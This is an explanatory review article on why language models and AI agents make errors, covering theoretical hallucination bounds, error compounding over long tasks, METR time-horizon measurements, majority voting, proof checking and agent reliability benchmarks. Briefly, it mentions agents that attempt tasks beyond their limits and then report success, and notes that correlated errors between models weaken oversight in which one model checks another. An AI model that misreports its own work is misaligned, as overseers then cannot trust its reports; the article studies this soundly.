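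Any language model can serve as the judge. Let E be the number of possible false statements and V the number of valid ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E, and it can make two kinds of mistake:

- **It accepts a false statement.** The model then generates that statement with a probability above 1/E, so a judge that accepts many false statements comes from a model that often generates them.
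- **It rejects a valid statement.** The model gives that statement a low probability. If the model is calibrated, its low-probability statements as a group must turn up as often in its output as in real text. The valid ones can account for only a little of that output, at most V/E, so false ones must fill the rest.

Adding the two together gives the bound:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − miscalibration

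For each person, there are 364 wrong birthdays and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers (V/E) is about 0.5%. If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of the birthday statements in the test, at least 19.5% of the birthday statements it generates will be wrong.

The link is useful because statisticians already understand why classifiers make mistakes. One reason is that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one trained only to predict text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also prove that a calibrated model can come very close to this minimum, so the bound can't be much higher.

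Another reason is that a model may be too weak. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence doesn't have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Switching to a better type of model removes these errors, which the weaker type can't avoid.

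The bound depends on calibration, and training tends to make base models calibrated. If a model gave its more likely statements too much or too little probability as a group, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its prediction loss, so training pushes the model to correct the imbalance. Later stages of training optimize for other goals and can make the model less calibrated.

### Tests that reward guessing

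Those later stages are partly meant to reduce falsehoods, yet many survive. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of a birthday can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from declining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

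Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% confident would lose an average of one point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline. At 95% confidence, it would gain an average of half a point. This scoring scheme applies Chow's rule for abstention, and it also requires the model's confidence to be trustworthy.

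This explanation is about incentives and does not establish a minimum level of error. If it is right, some hallucinations in current models come from a grading choice that developers could reverse.

### Does giving up calibration help?

Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as miscalibration grows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework even an uncalibrated model avoids hallucination only if it stops producing new statements. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. A model with an innovation rate of zero can't hallucinate, because the framework assumes everything in the training data is true.

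Suppose that a subject has at most 1,000 true statements, and that a million possible statements about it are absent from the training data. If the absent statements are all equally likely to be true, each has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. A model that devotes 10% of its output to new statements should hallucinate at a rate of at least 9.99% on average, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger training set doesn't weaken this bound if the share of new statements in the output stays the same, but it may lower that share because fewer statements are then new.

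The example also shows how harsh the assumption is. A model that has learned arithmetic can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down, with a far better than one in a thousand chance of being right. In this framework, "true" means only that the source of the training data contains the statement. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it said something not in Wikipedia, even if it were correct.

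Das and Srivastava tested the idea on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. After training on 2,350 customer reviews, the models had innovation rates that closely matched their hallucination rates, as assessed by one human judge and four AI judges. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the results are little evidence about factual truth. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models, and suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. That would be ideal for users, who rarely want a model that can only repeat its training data.

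### Data, retrieval and abstention

More data lowers the statistical floor when it covers more of the facts that people ask about. The improvement can be slow, because many facts are obscure and new ones appear every day. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection becomes. But the bound depends on the number of facts that appear only once divided by the number of documents, and that ratio can still fall.

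Retrieval, in which the system looks up documents before it answers, addresses the problem more directly. A birthday that appeared once in training is hard for a model to recall but easy to look up. Kalai and Vempala think their analysis justifies consulting a database, even one built entirely from the training data. Das and Srivastava count the retrieved documents as part of what the system has seen, so the system can still hallucinate by going beyond them.

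Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors that contradict a document the user has supplied, since checking against the document could catch them. The false statements in the clinical notes that Naito cites seem to be errors of this kind, so the bound gives no reason to treat their 1.47% rate as a floor.

Abstention can reduce the minimum hallucination rate to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is of little use because it can answer so few questions.

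The statistical proofs still support Naito better than the theorem he cites. If a company makes a calibrated model answer every question about obscure people from memory, the error probability cannot fall below some positive minimum while the training data stay the same, and expected errors grow in proportion to N. The company could avoid this by letting the model look things up or decline to answer.

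### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, reaches a conclusion similar to the 2024 theorem's but rejects its reasoning. He points out that real inputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a training set could in theory contain them all. He thinks the real difficulty is that the future may not resemble the past.

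He divides hallucinations into two types. In false memorisation, the model contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct it. In false generalisation, the model extends a pattern to a new case where the pattern fails. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns that food arrives at the same time every day and is right until the day it is slaughtered. No amount of past data can rule out an error like this.

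Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee doesn't refute his argument, because it requires training data from the same distribution as future questions. They also support his argument by proving that, for any amount of training data fixed in advance, there is a task and a distribution of inputs on which the trained model will be wrong at least half the time on average.

But that is a worst case, and the open-world argument contains no error rate. It shows that nobody can guarantee a correct answer to every future question, which Bowen Xu accepts is equally true of human experts. Where conditions change slowly, developers can notice new errors and retrain the model. Logic alone can't determine whether they can keep up, because that depends on the particular use.

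He also rejects abstention as a general cure. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, so it shouldn't decline every question it hasn't seen. That is a good objection to declining everything new, but a system can instead decline just the questions on which its confidence is low. He replies that any method for detecting errors must itself generalise to new cases and will sometimes fail, but a detector that catches most errors still reduces p.

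### Tasks that need too much computation

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to argue that language models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify that someone has done them correctly. This would matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of n characters made from the letters a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so the list for n = 30 has more than a billion entries. A model whose computing time grows much more slowly than the list cannot write it out once n is large enough.

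A model that can't do a task can still avoid a false answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is a valid reply when someone asks for the contents of an encrypted message without supplying the key. Bowen Xu adds that people can't solve such problems either. The model can also pass suitable work to an ordinary program, which may do it faster or check the result.

Many complexity results also concern the hardest cases of a problem. They show that no fast method solves every case, but a fast method may still solve nearly all the cases that come up in practice. The argument does apply to an agent that attempts a task beyond its limits and then reports success. Asking the model to check its own work may not reveal the error.

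### What each result establishes

In this table, a positive floor means a minimum error rate above zero on the inputs that a system would realistically receive.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Positive floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: diagonal argument | A model that is right on every input of every computable task | How often the failures occur in use | No |
| Suzuki and colleagues: negligible probability | Using the diagonal argument to explain frequent errors | How much data real tasks need, and what happens if inputs change | No; p can approach zero on any fixed distribution |
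| Kalai and Vempala: missing mass | A calibrated model that invents few falsehoods when many facts appear once | Facts that follow rules or appear often, and uncalibrated models | Yes, for one-off facts, but only for text without a prompt |
| Kalai and colleagues: judging and generating | A calibrated model that generates reliably what it can't judge reliably | Models that look things up or decline | Yes, for base models on facts without a pattern |
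| Das and Srivastava: innovation | Escaping through miscalibration while still producing new statements | Cases where the model has evidence about which new statements are true | Only where new statements are guesses |
| Bowen Xu: open world | A guarantee of correct answers in an unpredictable future | How often the future breaks the pattern | No rate given |
| Sikka and Sikka: complexity | Correct work on tasks beyond the model's computing limits | Easier tasks, outside tools and declining | Only if a fixed share of tasks exceeds the limits and the model attempts them |

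## Do small errors compound over long tasks, or can they be corrected?

Small errors compound when a task needs every step to be right and nobody catches the mistakes. Even a system that rarely errs on a single step will then fail most long tasks. For the same reason, a small gain in accuracy per step makes much longer tasks feasible. A system that checks its steps can also be far more reliable than the model inside it, though checking works less well when the checkers make the same mistakes as the model.

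### How the chances multiply

Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e whatever happened before, and nobody can undo a mistake. The first step succeeds with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)², and the whole task with this probability:

chance of success = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a task has n steps, each with an independent error probability e, the finished task's error probability p is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. When p is small, it is roughly n × e, so a task with ten times as many steps fails about ten times as often.

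Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that classifies 95% of images correctly. A large item may need up to 30 images. The chance of classifying all 30 correctly is 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5%, which leaves a 78.5% chance of at least one error. They conclude that we should expect a wrong overall result every time the system is used.

That is slightly overstated, because one item in five would have no wrong images. The result also depends on how the factory combines the images. If one alarm is enough to reject an item, the system will reject most sound items, but it will miss a crack visible in three images only if it fails on all three. That happens about once in 8,000 such items if the errors are independent.

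The formula also gives the number of steps a system can complete at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of all runs survive | Steps that 99% of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short tests can hide progress. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single questions, but it lets a system finish tasks ten times as long.

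### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the formula to language models in a March 2023 debate at New York University. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model generates each token from the tokens before it. He argued that each token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an n-token answer stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

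The argument assumes that every step has the same chance of error, independent of the other steps, and that the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues make the same assumptions for their formula.

Neither assumption fits language models well. Many tokens carry almost no risk, because a sentence can continue in several acceptable ways. A model can also notice a mistake and correct it later in the same answer. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably chain even four steps of a simple task, whereas R1 managed more than 100 by reasoning first. If every extra token added a risk of unrecoverable error, writing out the reasoning before answering would instead make a model less accurate.

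The formula is correct wherever its assumptions hold. Its steps should be the decisions that the model can get wrong and will not revisit, but LeCun mistakenly treated tokens as the steps.

### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed during a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

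All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best performer, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The model's accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history the model saw. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, many models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had become long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this decline. But when the researchers inserted wrong answers into the history, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely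 continuation of a text will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

Self-conditioning can't make the first error happen sooner, because until then the record contains no errors. If one mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning therefore doesn't change the chance of success. It matters when the system could still recover, and it means that a failed run may contain many errors instead of one.

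Reasoning before each answer can remedy this problem. Qwen3 models that did so stayed just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. For models that did not reason first, removing the earlier answers helped, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers then asked models to add as many numbers as they could in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The models date from 2025 and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues warn that real work involves many more possible actions and sources of error.

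### Ord's half-life model

In real work, it is often unclear what counts as a step. METR, a research organisation, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of them. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

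Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it has not failed already. This chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard gives the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

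The first comparison was encouraging, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes was about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that Ord was analysing, found that 80% horizons were generally between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant hazard rate much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about a tenth as long, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts 93 minutes. Measurement error may explain part of the gap, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Even the low end of that interval would imply an 80% horizon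 of 35 minutes, though the 27-minute estimate is uncertain too.

### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model and accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution. The distribution's shape parameter is 1 when the hazard is constant and lower when it declines. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task, and the effect is stronger for humans.

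However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with a constant hazard within each group. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 0.32. The overall hazard seems to decline because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier group. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

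The preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot settle whether the hazard falls during a task. If the fitted 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it was for Opus 4.5, the curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, or from tasks on which the hazard rises. Zhao then used repeated attempts at the same tasks and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

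METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives simpler evidence that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result all six times. Many of the failures therefore come from something the model can't do, not from bad luck on a step. Trying again won't fix those failures, but a better model may remove them.

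The choice of hazard model matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal for high-stakes use. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, its 99% horizon is a little over four minutes under a constant hazard, but about 15 seconds under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few badly designed tasks could distort the result.

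### How fast have time horizons grown?

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

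The first four rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons in January on a larger set of tasks, so Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon here than on the original set. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. The last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

The estimated doubling time depends on the year from which it is measured. METR's January estimates were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Under Ord's original model, a doubling time of four months, which lies between the last two estimates, would multiply the half-life by eight each year and divide the hazard by eight. If agents complete a task 50% of the time today, they would complete it 92% of the time after a year, 98.9% after two and 99.9% after three. The hazard would fall by a factor of only 3.6 a year with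 a doubling time of 196 days, and by a factor of 17 with one of 89 days.

These gains appear only if the task stays the same. If users respond to each improvement by assigning tasks eight times as long, the success rate stays at 50%. A growing horizon therefore doesn't mean the error rate in actual use is falling.

A longer 50% horizon doesn't guarantee progress at higher success rates. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Across models, though, Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, and METR expects the trend to be similar at still higher success rates.

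The recent figures are also less reliable than the early ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change doubling times by less than 10%.

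Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published a new version of the measure in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker where success depended on judgment. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations,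 and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

An AI company's internal figures also suggest slower progress on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the hazard is constant within each group of tasks, it roughly halved in those seven months. A four-month doubling time would have cut it by more than two-thirds.

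Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle. The comparison is inexact because the tasks differ and OpenAI's success rates are estimates. But it is a good reason not to use METR's doubling time as the rate at which errors fall in a hospital or a law firm.

Some failed tasks also cause no harm. If a program doesn't run, for example, the user notices at once. METR's success rates don't separate harmless failures like this from the errors that add to expected loss.

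### Catching errors before they spread

Suppose that a check after each step catches and repairs a fraction c of the errors. The chance of success becomes:

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

If a model errs on 1% of steps and a check catches and corrects nine in ten of those errors, the remaining error rate is 0.1%. Half of all runs then complete 693 steps without an uncorrected error, instead of 69. A model that made one-tenth as many errors would achieve the same gain without the check.

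Checks can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In the inspection example, the factory could take a second image wherever the system raises an alarm, and reject an item only if both images show a fault. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound item falls from 78.5% to about 7%. But the system has to recognise a real fault twice, so its chance of missing a crack visible in only one place rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

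Some agents already correct some of their own mistakes. A programming agent, for example, can run its code, read the error message and try again. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. The agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback that a step had gone wrong.

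### Voting

Several models, or several attempts by one model, can also decide an answer by majority vote. Suppose that each voter is wrong 10% of the time, the errors are independent, and wrong voters all choose the same wrong answer. Three voters give the wrong result if two or all three of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five voters, the probability is 0.86%.

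Majority voting works best on small steps. If a model is 99% accurate on each of 100 steps, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. If three independent models vote on every step, the error rate per step falls to 0.03% and the task succeeds 97% of the time. If the three models instead do the whole task separately, at least two of them get it right only 30% of the time, which is worse than using one model. Sinha and colleagues took the majority answer from several complete attempts at their task and found only a marginal improvement.

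*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi to test MAKER, a system that uses voting on small steps. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A single model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

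MAKER had separate agents vote on each move. Each agent saw only the overall strategy and the current position of the disks, so it had no record of earlier mistakes to imitate. This should prevent self-conditioning. The system completed more than a million steps with no errors.

This is less surprising given how quickly voting can reduce errors. If each voter erred independently on 1% of moves, a majority vote among three would still make about 312 errors over the whole puzzle. With seven voters, there would be a 70% chance of finishing without an error, and with nine, a 99% chance. Adding two voters divides the error rate by about 30, so the number of voters has to grow only slowly as the task gets longer. MAKER uses a different voting rule.

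The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that probabilistic systems must fail at long tasks, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary work. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to execute it, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle without a language model. Each position also has one correct next move, so votes are easy to count. In contrast, two good legal memos on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and nobody can list in advance all the steps needed to write one.

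### Errors that voters share

Voting removes errors only when the voters make different ones. A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate systems fail together for one reason, such as a false statement in their shared training data. Suppose each voter is still wrong in 10% of cases, but in 2% of cases all of them are wrong for the same reason.

| Voters | Error rate with independent errors | Error rate with a 2% common-cause failure |
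|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

Adding voters cannot bring the system's error rate below 2%. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the Hanoi puzzle, even a common-cause failure rate of 0.01% would cause about 105 errors, so the models' shared errors on that task must have been very rare. Shared errors may not be so rare on open questions, as in the earlier example of the model that favours Sydney as Australia's capital.

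Using models from different companies should help if they fail on different questions. But companies train their models on much of the same text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports correlated errors across hundreds of models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) concludes that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and describes this as a problem for AI oversight, in which one model checks another's work.

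This trend makes automatic checking less effective than the independent calculation suggests, but it does not by itself make the combined system worse over time. The lowest error rate that voting can reach is the rate of shared errors, which depends on how often models err and how much their errors overlap. If models err in 10% of cases and share a fifth of those errors, this limit is 2%. If better models err in 1% of cases and share half of those errors, it is 0.5%. Greater similarity cancels the gain from capability only if the overlap grows by as large a factor as the error rate falls. Because the overlap cannot exceed 100%, the limit can never be higher than the models' own error rate.

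The limit also applies to a particular group of voters rather than to the task. A checker with different information can catch an error that all the models share. If they all name the wrong capital for Australia, for example, looking it up in an atlas would help more than asking ten more models.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal verification replaces the vote with a proof. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what a program must do or what a theorem claims. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker such as Lean, which is a deterministic program, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, unless the checker has a fault. Developers keep the part of the checker that has to be trusted small so that others can examine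 it closely.

With a checker of this kind, the model's own error rate hardly affects the reliability of accepted results. Suppose a model writes a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. The checker rejects the rest, and in 500 independent attempts the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Compounding now raises the chance of success, because one valid proof is enough. If every attempt fails, the system can abstain, so a weak model leads to wasted computing time instead of false results. Naito exempts such fields from his theory for this reason.

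The checker doesn't test whether the specification describes what people wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof of that would be valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. For a program that controls a drug pump, a proof could guarantee that the dose never exceeds the stated maximum, but not that a doctor chose the right maximum or that the sensor measures the patient's weight correctly.

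The number of specification errors need not grow with output, because people can write one specification, review it carefully and use it to check millions of results. But an error in that specification can lead to common-cause failure, since every result that relies on the missing or mistaken requirement can be wrong in the same way.

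## How fast do error rates fall as models improve?

Expected loss falls only if the error probability shrinks faster than volume grows. When developers run successive models on the same test, the newer one usually makes fewer errors, but the reduction ranges from about 20% to more than 90%. The best evidence of stagnation concerns the slightly different question of whether an AI agent performs equally well on every attempt.

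### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 tasks involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the 26 tasks they used from τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers.

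The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. From the results, they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What it measures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Little improvement |
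| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new formats and rewording | Already near the maximum for failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches actual success | Better average confidence, but mixed results at telling which tasks will fail |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

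The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

An early draft covered 14 models and gave consistency scores between 30% and 75%, according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. Readers later found a mistake in how the draft calculated outcome consistency, so those figures may be out of date. The newest models in the final version are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

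### A score that rewards consistent failure

Outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, uses this formula:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2s − 1)²

Here s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. With five runs, the task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all or none of them, 0.36 if it succeeds in one or four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in two or three.

Suppose two agents each have 60% accuracy on ten tasks. One always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other solves each task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. The first agent is much easier to manage, because a company can find out which four tasks not to give it.

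The consistency formula gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and a new model succeeds in three, the error rate falls from 100% to 40%, but the consistency score also falls, from 1 to 0.04. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

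The robustness scores have a similar limitation because they divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy. A model whose accuracy drops from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 90% to 81%, but under the changed conditions the first model fails 55% of the time and the second 19%.

Rabanser and colleagues chose these metrics to separate reliability from accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That is a good reason to measure reliability, especially for anyone who tests an agent once and expects the same result next time. But the p in the expected-loss formula is an average error rate, which fell on both benchmarks as accuracy rose, so their finding doesn't show that p has stopped falling.

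The predictability results matter more for losses, because declining tasks is useful only if a system can predict when it is likely to be wrong. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying which tasks to decline. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could distinguish their successes from their failures to some extent, but newer models were not noticeably better at it.

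### Do larger models make more random errors?

One advantage of an inconsistent agent is that repeated attempts can cancel out its random errors. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is random and how this share changes with model size. They asked the same model each question at least 30 times. In their usage, bias is a model's tendency to make the same mistake on every attempt, and variance is the scatter between attempts. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence".

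Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did better on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as total error falls sharply. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The variance share rises from 25% to 60%, but total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and variance also falls. A forum post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the same objection with a more extreme example. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as highly incoherent, even though its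 total error is tiny.

The variance share also rose with reasoning length in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had a higher variance share but were wrong about as often. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the higher variance share may reflect the questions instead of the models, because a longer chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices seem plausible.

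Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers to difficult science questions. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the example above, averaging six answers would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.05. Averaging works only when a system can make several attempts before it acts, and the researchers point out that agents often take irreversible actions.

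### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model can lower its hallucination rate by knowing more or by declining more questions, so the rate means little without the share of questions it declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, reports enough figures to separate the two. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines the rate as follows:

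hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined answers)

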